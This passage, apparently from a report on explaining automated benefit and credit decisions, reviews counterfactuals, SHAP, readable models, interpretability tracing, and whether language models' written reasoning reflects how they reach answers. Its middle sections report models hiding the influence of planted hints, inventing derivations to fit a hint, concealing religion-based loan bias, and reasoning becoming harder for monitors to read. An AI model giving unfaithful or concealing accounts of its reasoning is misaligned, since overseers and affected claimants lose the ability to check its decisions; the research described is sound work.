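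The results depend heavily on how we measure distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, which the dataset recorded only as black or white. They then searched for a change that would give an average prediction to a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Using a distance that treated a point of grade average and a point on the exam alike, the search raised his grade average to 8.4, which is far outside the normal range. Wachter and colleagues then divided each change by how much that input typically varies between students and added up the results, which favours changing few inputs. This time the search kept his grade average at 2.7 and raised his exam score to 34.9.

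The same experiment shows that a single counterfactual can fail to reveal discrimination. For black students with low predictions, the program proposed a higher exam score and a change of race to white, which showed that the network depended on race. For white students, it proposed only a different exam score, although the network was the same. So if a counterfactual changes Dale's ethnicity, she has evidence that ethnicity affected the result, but a counterfactual that leaves it unchanged isn't evidence either way.

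The search also has no model of how the world works, so it changes one input and keeps the rest constant, even if nobody could do that in real life. This matters less if Dale is looking for mistakes in her file. If she learns that a specialist's letter would have reversed the refusal, and she sent one in March, she can complain that it wasn't taken into account.

### What one explanation implies about a complex model

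The lender's adviser knew that the model had two inputs and four possible scores, but people often know almost nothing about a large model except that training produced it. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (since retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*), Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what one explanation adds in that situation.

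They start with the set of models that could be the real one, given everything the recipient already knows. Dale's score rules out the models that would have scored her differently. The explanation then rules out any remaining models for which it would be false. If it rules out none, it is trivial. For example, "the model refused you because its score was 0.80" is perfectly faithful but trivial.

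An explanation is informative only if the models it leaves possible form a less flexible set than before, so ruling out a few odd models isn't enough. Günther and colleagues measure flexibility by drawing random cases, assigning them random verdicts and finding how closely the best-fitting model in the set can match those verdicts. This is a standard quantity in learning theory called Rademacher complexity. If the remaining models match random verdicts as well as before, we learn nothing general from the explanation about how the model treats other people.

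By this definition, most popular tools fail when the model could be arbitrarily complex. SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, which reach a result through a series of yes-or-no questions. Dale's SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its scores for people, real or imaginary, who share at least one exact value with her. A deep enough tree can treat everyone else in any way without changing that average or those scores. Ordinary counterfactual explanations also fail, since they establish the verdict for only one other point. Günther and colleagues add that collecting more explanations won't help if each is uninformative by itself.

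They also show that SHAP values can depend on scores that never affect anybody. If two inputs are always equal in real records, changing the model's scores for cases where the inputs differ could change the SHAP values without changing how the model treats any real person.

Additional assumptions can reverse these results. SHAP becomes informative if we know a limit on the tree's depth. A counterfactual becomes informative if we know a limit on how fast the score can change and also learn the score at the altered point. The developer can also strengthen the explanation by guaranteeing that it holds for a whole region around the case. For example, a counterfactual is informative even about very complex models if it comes with proof that no smaller change, in any combination of inputs, would have reversed the decision. The usual software searches for a nearby point but doesn't provide this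 proof.

Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind are unsuitable for audits and high-risk decisions unless developers also vouch that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. That seems right for an auditor, who wants to know how the model treats people in general, but it is less clear for Dale. If the agency truthfully tells her that her claim would have succeeded with one particular letter added, the statement is uninformative in the technical sense, but it may be all she wants to know. The theorem shows why acting on it is risky. If her next application also has two more pages and a later date, the explanation does not guarantee that it will succeed.

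An explanation can also be informative without being useful. SHAP counts as informative about models that assign one score to each cell of a small, known grid, and the lender's table is close to that case. The attributions excluded most possible tables, but the applicant still didn't know whether to pay off her debts. Günther and colleagues say that an explanation must be informative to be useful, but that this isn't enough. They also say they haven't yet measured how much information an explanation carries.

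### What legal experts found lacking

People who have to use explanations run into more ordinary problems. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed several kinds of explanation to academics and professionals who specialise in EU data protection law. They approached about thirty experts, received nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

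The experts played the internal legal consultant of a bank that refused credit on the basis of an opaque model. State and colleagues had trained the model on real German credit data, and it was right about 81.5% of the time. Each expert considered two customers refused as high-risk, one correctly and one wrongly. Everyone saw a SHAP chart of the inputs that mattered most across all customers. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual refusal: a SHAP chart for that customer, a table of altered applications that the model would have accepted, and a pair of if-then rules, one for the refusal and one for a different result.

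The general chart did worst. Experts complained that it contained nothing about the customer, and one wrote that nobody could build a coherent argument for creditworthiness on it alone. Another, a lawyer, suspected without using any mathematics that the chart was misleading, because it seemed to suggest that moving money from savings to a current account would improve the customer's chances. The lender's applicant could make the same mistake.

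Opinions on the individual explanations varied more. The experts liked the table of altered applications for naming specific facts, and a small majority thought it would help a customer contest the refusal. They split evenly on whether the individual SHAP chart would. They thought neither was adequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair, and one said the altered applications hadn't helped to assess the risk of discrimination. Opinions on the rules varied most, ranging from hardly helpful to clearer than the other explanations. Several experts doubted that an average customer would understand the explanations, and some said they had trouble themselves. The experts often asked for plain text instead of charts.

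The experts' answers did not differ noticeably depending on whether the model had been right about the customer. Only nine experts took part, and only four of them saw the rules, so the findings are informed opinions rather than measurements. State and colleagues do not claim that the results apply generally. They also assumed that the bank was honest and that its explanations were true to the model. Even in this best case, the experts' main complaint was that the explanations left out what they needed to judge lawfulness.

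That complaint follows from how the tools work. A SHAP value or a counterfactual describes the model's behaviour, but whether a refusal is lawful depends on how that behaviour relates to a rule that was never part of the computation. Dale's tribunal would therefore have the same difficulty even if the chart described the model perfectly.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018) goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that institutions should stop adding explanations to opaque models and instead use models that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a points system with a few inputs. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't be unfaithful.

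Rudin mainly criticises stand-in models, which imitate the opaque model. If a stand-in did this perfectly, nobody would need the original, so every useful stand-in must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the original 90% of the time gives a wrong account of a tenth of cases, and the reader can't tell which. Even a stand-in that agrees almost always may use different inputs. Rudin thinks this happened when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica fitted its own simple model, which included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS may instead have used age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Rudin's argument has less force against counterfactual explanations, which are narrow but can be entirely true of the model.

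Readable models also make mistakes easier to catch. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of these entries, about 73% of people will have at least one error in their record. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current crime is. Judges are expected to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. With a readable model, judges could see that it was left out.

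The same would be true for Marsh. If the agency's model were a list of rules, and one rule was to refuse anyone who could sit for three hours, he would see immediately that this wasn't the statute's test, which requires a full day. A SHAP chart could show him that sitting time mattered a great deal without showing him the threshold.

Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models must be less accurate. She calls this trade-off a myth, at least for data in tables of meaningful facts. Lundberg and Lee, by contrast, took it for granted in 2017 that the most accurate models for large datasets are often too complex even for experts to interpret. Rudin's best-known example is a model with three rules, based by her account on age and past crimes, that predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. In her work on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms performed within 1% of each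 other on a fixed dataset. Her team could read the results, which let them find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, and their most accurate final models were simple ones.

These examples show that complexity doesn't always help, but they are old, and Rudin chose them. Equal accuracy also doesn't show that either model is good enough to use for decisions about people. In other cases, the more complex model was more accurate. The readable pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues preferred was less accurate than the neural network it replaced. Rudin also grants that deep learning brought large gains in image recognition, though she believes researchers can make image models somewhat readable without losing accuracy. The more recent evidence that Buijsman reviewed shows no clear trade-off in either direction.

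Some useful models may also fall between a list of rules and a model with no guaranteed properties. Günther and colleagues point to accurate image classifiers whose output changes only gradually as the input changes. Nobody could understand such a model by reading it, but its smoothness is the sort of property that makes an explanation informative.

An agency can train a readable model on the same old claims and compare it with the opaque one on files that neither has processed before, without settling the general question. It needs many test files. With 1,000, chance can easily move an accuracy figure near 95% by more than a percentage point in either direction, so a small gap between the models may not be real. If the readable model really is less accurate, the agency has to decide whether giving Marsh and Dale reasons they can dispute is worth the lost accuracy.

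Rudin's advice is hardest to follow when the evidence is ordinary writing. The agency can turn Dale's age into numbers more easily than it can three letters from doctors who disagree. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) argues that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree, and that institutions have already built language models into their work. He proposes limiting the language model to reading the documents and suggesting values for a fixed list of facts. A Bayesian network, a diagram of facts linked by stated probabilities, would then do the reasoning. Experts and legal authorities would draw up the diagram in advance, and any change would need formal approval.

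One of Leonelli's examples is benefit eligibility. The network would always include employment status, income, residency and contribution record. If the language model suggested facts that didn't fit together, the network would send it back to the documents with a more specific question. Dale could then challenge a particular fact or a particular link in the diagram.

So far this is only a design. Leonelli describes the translation from language into the network's variables as the least certain part, and that step is now the opaque one. If the language model misreads the specialist's letter, the network will calculate correctly from a false fact. But opacity is much less of a problem at this step, because Marsh can check the letter to see how long the specialist thought Dale could sit, whereas he couldn't check how an opaque model had weighed it. Probabilities don't suit some eligibility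 questions, though. Whether Dale's contributions met a legal minimum is a matter of arithmetic, and the agency would do better to use an ordinary rule.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers, whose work Caputo hopes courts could use, examine the computation itself. They look for internal features, which are parts of a network's activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. If they suppress a feature and the output changes, they have evidence that the network was using it. A SHAP value can't provide this kind of evidence because the method doesn't alter anything between input and output.

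In March 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced how a language model called Claude 3.5 Haiku produced individual outputs. In one test they described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and several other symptoms, and asked what further symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested disturbed vision. The trace ran through features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question had not mentioned. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested a different symptom. This showed that the intermediate step was part of how the model reached its answer, which a plausible explanation written by the model could not have shown.

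For a reviewer, the most promising use of these tools is to look for factors that aren't themselves inputs. Rerunning Dale's claim with a different clinic code could miss discrimination if the model inferred her ethnicity from her surname, clinic and postcode together. An investigator who found a feature for ethnicity in the model could suppress it and see whether the refusal remained. Finding the feature alone would prove little, because a network can represent a fact without using it in the decision.

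The method was a long way from routine use on case files. The Anthropic researchers got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also studied a more readable approximation of the model, so they had to confirm their findings by intervening in the original. Anthropic said at the time that understanding one trace took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of a few dozen words. At three hours each, one person would need more than three years to get through 2,000 recommended refusals, and Dale's file is much longer than those prompts.

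Caputo's doubts about such techniques are more recent, and they suggest that nobody should promise Dale a reliable trace of how her claim was refused. An agency could more realistically investigate the model once, before deciding any claims. If researchers found a feature that represented ethnicity and confirmed that it affected recommendations, the agency could withdraw the model, or at least use software to record how active the feature was in each claim and send the claims with the highest activity to a senior assessor.

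## Are the reasons a language model writes the ones that produced its answer?

The legal experts who struggled with charts often asked for plain text instead, and a language model can supply it. Suppose the agency replaces its old model with a language model that reads Dale's whole file and returns a page of reasoning, followed by a recommendation to refuse. The page summarises both medical reports and gives more weight to the one that found her fit for a full day of seated work. Marsh can follow every sentence, but he doesn't know whether the page describes how the model reached its recommendation.

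A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its answer. Some models write one because the user asks them to think step by step, and others because their training rewarded it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras's theorem to get 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Writing out the steps often improves the answer, because the model can solve several small problems instead of one large one.

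A language model writes its reasoning the same way it writes its answer, one word or piece of a word at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. The reasoning can therefore influence the answer. But it isn't a record of the computation, because nothing in the process copies what happens inside the network into the text.

### Why the text and the computation can differ

Many parts of a neural network work at once, but written reasoning has to present steps one after another. When asked for the square root of 144, a model might both recall that 12 times 12 is 144 and calculate the root. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which researchers deleted the multiplication from the written reasoning, and the model still answered 12.

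A model may also describe a method it didn't use, or only partly used. The Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found that it combined a calculation with something like a table of remembered sums. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, presumably because people explain addition that way. In another test, the researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value to fit.

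Training may widen the gap. Šekrst (2026) points out in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* that developers reward models for giving reasons that satisfy human evaluators, and those may not be the reasons behind the answer.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Its steps must affect the answer. The answer must depend on the stated reasoning rather than on something else. The text must include every critical factor, though not every operation in the network. The steps should also be sound reasoning, but this condition is less strict because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

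### How a planted hint works

Researchers usually can't see what really caused an answer, so they plant a cause themselves and check whether the reasoning mentions it. With the triangle, the test could go like this:

1. The researcher asks for the perimeter and offers four possible answers. The model chooses 30 cm.
2. The researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor of geometry believes the answer is 32 cm.
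3. If the model still chooses 30 cm, the researcher leaves the case out. If it switches to 32 cm, the hint probably caused the switch, because nothing else in the question changed.
4. Another language model then reads the reasoning. If the reasoning relies openly on the professor's opinion, it passes. If it works through Pythagoras's theorem, claims that 5, 12 and 13 add up to 32, and never mentions the professor, it fails.

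If the model switches to the hinted answer on 40 of 100 questions and its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40, the acknowledgement rate is 25%.

Researchers have to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) counts a remark that an option seems to be the expected answer, but not an independent derivation that ends at the hinted option. Researchers also have to account for chance, because a model that switches answers at random on a four-option question will land on the hinted option a third of the time. In those cases, the hint had no influence for the reasoning to report. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by asking open-ended questions. It also uses only wrong hints, and only questions that the model gets right without a hint.

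### What the hint experiments found

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 with two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose B when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for it that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

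Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. Chen and colleagues tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so Marsh shouldn't take a long, detailed page as a sign that nothing is missing.

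In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 models whose developers publish or license the trained network. The hints changed the model's answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint. It did in 69.7% of cases overall, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge the hint more often.

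Young also scored the same cases with a word search for phrases such as "the professor said", followed by a vote of three other language models on the cases that the search had missed. The rates depended heavily on the kind of hint and on who judged it:

| Source of the hinted answer | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search and vote |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
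| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in data attached to the question | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is largest for the professor. Nearly all the reasoning mentioned him, so the word search counted it, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half of it as giving his opinion as a reason for the answer.

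DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, against 39% in Chen and colleagues' version. To explain the gap, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless readers know which hints and scoring rule were used. Even at 74.8%, about a quarter of the answers influenced by a hint came with reasoning that didn't acknowledge that influence.

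The hints most often missing from the written reasoning were an earlier answer and an expert's opinion. Benefit files contain very similar information, such as a previous refusal or a senior doctor's note. Quiz questions are very different from medical files, but the agency could reasonably test whether a previous refusal affects its model's answer without appearing in the reasoning.

### Editing the reasoning

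Another test changes the model's written reasoning but not the question. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut short Claude models' reasoning, added mistakes to it or rephrased it, and then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after a step's meaning is reversed, that step probably had little effect on the answer. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks, and larger models seemed to depend on it less.

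Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of single reasoning steps without rewriting any. They stopped a small model after each step in a mathematics problem, let it finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made an error. The two sentences looked equally important, but the first made no difference to the model's chance of reaching that answer. The second time, the model found a wrong sign in a point's coordinates, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%. Language models that read the reasoning could only partly pick out the steps that mattered, even after special training, and did worst when the final answer was correct.

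Marsh has the same problem with the page about Dale. It may mention the doctor's finding and the gap in her treatment, but he can't tell from the wording whether either affected the recommendation.

Editing tests also have weaknesses. An answer may stay the same when a step is removed because the network can reach it another way. It may also change only because the edited text is so odd that the model would never have written it. And these tests can't reveal a factor the text leaves out. For example, a previous refusal could lead the model to describe Dale's evidence less favourably, and the recommendation could then depend entirely on that description. Every edit would show that the text mattered, even though it never mentioned the refusal.

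### Changing the case

Researchers can find factors missing from a model's stated reasoning by changing the input and comparing the results. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to hiring, loans and university admissions. The program uses a language model to list details that might affect a decision, writes versions of each application with and without each detail, and submits both to the model under test. It reports a detail if the detail shifts decisions by more than chance would explain and the tested model's reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

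Two versions of a loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, writing that the applicant's debts were too high for his income, and approved the other, writing that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed.

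The seven models showed other shifts of about this size. In hiring, several slightly favoured women or candidates with names common among Black Americans. In most of the other combinations of model and detail, the model cited the detail in its reasoning, so the program dropped that detail.

Both loan texts are plausible, and a reviewer who saw only one would have no reason to object. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* that when a model defers to users' stated opinions, each response may seem coherent, and the fault appears only when someone compares several.

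A model's general statements about which factors matter can also be unreliable. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) studied immigration decisions with GPT-3.5, an older model. The model wrote that gender should not influence the outcome, but its choices slightly favoured women.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues conclude from results like these that nobody should accept a chain of thought as an explanation without further checks. They worry that researchers already do. They had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, and found that 21.7% treated the written reasoning as an account of how the model worked, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. They want researchers who treat it this way to test whether the reasoning is faithful, but they would still use the text for communication and monitoring.

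They consider some failures worse than others. A text that rationalises a hinted answer is misleading, but one that mentions only one of several routes to the answer may be useful once somebody has validated it. Sometimes the model corrects a mistake without saying so, for example by writing that a triangle's third side is 16 cm and later using 13 cm. The answer is then right even though the written reasoning is wrong, and an attentive reader can spot the inconsistency.

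In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the evidence from hints. They argue that a text that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short text has to leave things out. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, and at least 80% of the texts failed the hint test. They then gave the failed texts other tests. One replaced the whole text with three dots, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings. Another made the model unlearn individual steps, and for one model, at least half of the texts the test could assess contained a step that mattered.

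The models also tried each question many times. With the professor's hint, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in attached data or marked with black squares, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations is sound, and it matters to a researcher who wants to know whether the text has any connection with the computation. It helps Dale less, because if her ethnicity affected the recommendation and the page omits it, she lacks the one fact she needs, whether we call the page incomplete or unfaithful. Marsh gets only one page, so it doesn't help him that the sixteenth attempt might have mentioned her ethnicity.

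A stronger argument for written reasons is that they help predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make predictions about people, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain each one. Five other models then guessed what each of the 18 would say about a similar person, with and without seeing its explanation. The explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the guessers' accuracy without them and a perfect score. Going from 70% to 79% correct, for example, would close 30% of the gap. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger, which suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model itself.

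But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five guessing models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to keep going, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A tribunal would ask an official who gave a reason like that why he hadn't followed it in the next case.

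Some researchers argue that on hard problems the written reasoning is the computation, because the model can't reach the answer without writing down intermediate results. Du and colleagues' measurements partly support this. Responses to difficult competition problems almost always contained at least one step that mattered, while responses to easy problems contained one less often. But longer reasoning improved their small model's results mainly on problems it was already likely to get right before the first step. Some of the benefit of extra text may not come from its meaning, since models in other experiments solved more problems when researchers added meaningless dots.

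It isn't clear whether a model needs to write out its reasoning to assess a benefit claim. Weighing two medical reports doesn't take a long calculation, and a large model could probably recommend a decision without writing anything first. The agency can test this by asking for recommendations without reasoning. If they nearly always match the ones made with reasoning, the agency can't trust the written reasoning on the grounds that the model needed it.

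### Reasoning that is useful to a monitor

A partly unfaithful text can still help someone notice a problem. A model that plans something improper may write down part of the plan, and a monitor (a person or program that watches for such behaviour) needs only enough of it to raise an alarm. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that researchers often confuse monitorability with faithfulness. Faithfulness concerns the computation behind the output, whereas a behaviour is monitorable if a given monitor can detect it in new cases better than some simple baseline. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the text.

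In one study, Li and colleagues had a model called DeepSeek-14B look for security flaws in computer code, and altered an internal pattern associated with identifying a flaw. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random alterations, which is some evidence that the step the model described had a counterpart inside the network. They then asked a jury of three language models to grade the analyses. The jury was given the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer, but it graded only 42% correctly, while always giving the most common grade would have scored 53%. Across this model and two others, the jury marked only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as incorrect. Two people given the same material agreed moderately well, so the analyses could be graded with some consistency.

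Their other study used an authority's opinion as a hint. A monitor could identify which answers the hint had changed, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. Seven attempts to isolate a compact mechanism inside the network failed. The monitor's success did not show that the reasoning was faithful or that reading it helped the monitor.

These are small studies of particular models and monitors, but they show that the agency can't infer one property from the other. Monitorability can also get worse from one model to the next. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor.

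### When there is little to read

So far we have assumed that Marsh sees the text the model wrote before answering. Many providers show users only a summary of that text, or just the final answer with a short explanation. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can remove hesitations, changes of direction and corrections, which a reader needs to judge how firm a conclusion is. It can also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, or add claims that the original text didn't contain.

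In Young's rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the responses influenced by the hint mentioned it in the reasoning, but only about 28.6% did so in the answer shown to the user. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but it might be partly brevity, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, an official who saw only the answer would have missed the reference. If the page on Marsh's screen is a summary, he should know that, and the agency should ask its supplier for the original text or at least for a comparison of the two.

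Other designs leave less text to disclose. In a standard model, the reasoning comes out of the network as words and goes back in. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) describes "looped" models, which pass the output of one block of the network through the same block several times without turning it into words. This can save a lot of computing power, but people can't read the intermediate results. The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had used the method in part of Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited its use so that the reasoning stays legible. Some of the experts Kahn interviewed were less concerned about Astra than about other companies taking the method further.

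Further training could make the text less informative even if the model's design stays the same. Šekrst reports a warning from Korbak and colleagues that rewarding a model mainly for correct answers does nothing to keep its reasoning readable.

### What Marsh can take from the page

Marsh can check the page's claims against Dale's file and its rule against the statute. These checks work whether or not the page gives the reasons that produced the answer. He still has to read the rest of the file, since the page may have left out evidence against its conclusion.

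If the page relies on something improper, such as the code of Dale's clinic, he should set the recommendation aside and report it, even though the code may have had no real effect.

Finding no improper factor in the reasoning is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose, as an illustration, that an improper factor decided 100 of 1,000 refusals, and that the reasoning mentions it in 25% of those cases and in no others. Then 975 pages won't mention the factor, but it will have decided 75 of those refusals. So when Marsh finds nothing in the page, the chance that an improper factor decided Dale's refusal falls only from 10% to 7.7%. If the reasoning mentioned the factor 75% of the time, the chance would fall to 2.7%. Nobody knows the right rate for benefit claims, because the published rates come mostly from quiz questions with planted hints.

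So if Dale suspects discrimination, the agency has to investigate it without relying on the page. It can rerun her claim several times with a different surname or clinic, but a shift as small as the one in the loan study would hardly ever show up in a single file. To find it, the agency would need to submit altered versions of thousands of claims and compare the recommendations. The same method can test the reasons the model does give. If the model writes that a recent specialist's report outweighs an older one, the agency can swap the dates and see whether the recommendations change accordingly. It should repeat these tests whenever the supplier changes the model, because even models from the same developer can differ. The acknowledgement rates of the two DeepSeek models in Young's study differed by 15 percentage points.

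## Do reviewers catch more errors when they are shown explanations?

Researchers can test whether a chart, a counterfactual or a page of written reasons would help someone like Marsh catch a model's mistakes. They usually ask people to decide a series of cases with known answers. Everyone sees an AI system's recommendation, but only some also see an explanation, and the researchers compare how often each group decides correctly. Ideally, an explanation would reduce both overreliance, which is following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right.

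### How people treat advice without explanations

In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. According to *Accuracy is not all you need!*, participants first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing one from a system that was right 86% of the time. They earned extra money for each correct answer. They were right 55.5% of the time without the advice and 53.9% with it, though they could have scored 86% by always accepting the system's answer. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases.

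Telling people how accurate a system is helps less than one might expect. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues, people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and still agreed 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier work in which showing the system's confidence in each answer brought people's trust closer to the system's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because they couldn't tell which answers were right among those with the same score.

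Professionals can also rely too much on AI. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on the task and clicked through less of the material. Experienced recruiters were more likely to think for themselves, which improved their results with the weaker system and worsened them with the better one.

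*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people using an AI system did better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the two, people or system, working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the system, and to do worse than the system when the system was better. In one set of experiments with the same design, the system was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the system, which was still less accurate than the system alone. On the birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the system.

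Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, Marsh is in the worse position, because his model is better at the task than he is.

### What an explanation adds on average

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) gives the most direct estimate, pooling 33 studies in which people classified cases. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) Most of the explanations described a model's behaviour, using methods such as feature attributions and counterfactuals, but some showed people similar past cases.

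People who saw both a recommendation and an explanation did clearly better than people who saw neither, by an average of 0.52 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary). Most of that gain came from the recommendation. Adding an explanation to the recommendation improved scores by 0.09 standard deviations. If officials' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be a gain of less than one percentage point.

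Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias. The rating was worse if, for example, the researchers had excluded many participants from the analysis or didn't say how they had assigned people to groups. Explanations added 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The kind of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions added 0.11, similar cases 0.07, and counterfactuals −0.02, but chance could easily have produced differences of that size.

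Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and systems performed together, and suggested that researchers might give the topic less attention. They included only experiments that reported how people and the system each performed alone, so their sample differs from Haag's, though the two reviews cover some of the same period.

### Higher accuracy without more caught errors

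An explanation can make reviewers' decisions more accurate without helping them notice errors. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and reviewers accept 80% of its recommendations whether they are right or wrong. They accept 64 right recommendations and overturn 4 wrong ones, so 68 decisions are correct. If explanations merely persuade reviewers to accept 90% of recommendations, right or wrong, they accept 72 right ones and overturn 2 wrong ones, so 74 decisions are correct. Accuracy rises by six percentage points even though reviewers catch half as many errors.

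This makes the averages much harder to interpret, because someone who wants Marsh to be a safeguard cares mostly about what happens when the system's recommendation is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed that earlier studies found gains from explanations only where the system alone was better than both the people and the combined team. There, people improve just by agreeing with the system more often. Bansal and colleagues therefore tested systems about as accurate as the participants. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) lists their work among several studies in which explanations made people agree with a system whether it was right or wrong.

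Recent studies show why it matters to report results for right and wrong advice separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice based on several types of data, either as a single recommendation or broken down by type. Written explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on the advice appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one format and 3.8 in the other. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain therefore came from people following good advice more often.

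*Unveiling the Hidden Layer* suggests why explanations can both reduce and increase the harm from bad advice. In an online experiment, 200 people classified prices with AI advice, and some were also shown which features had influenced the advice. The explanation directly reduced the harm from bad advice, but it also made people consider the system more competent and assign it more of the responsibility, and these attitudes were associated with more harm from bad advice. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often good advice corrected people. They varied the explanation but not people's attitudes, so the evidence that these attitudes increased the harm is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the explanation itself. Still, an official who feels that the system is responsible for the result is less likely to be an effective check on it.

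### Explanations that people can check

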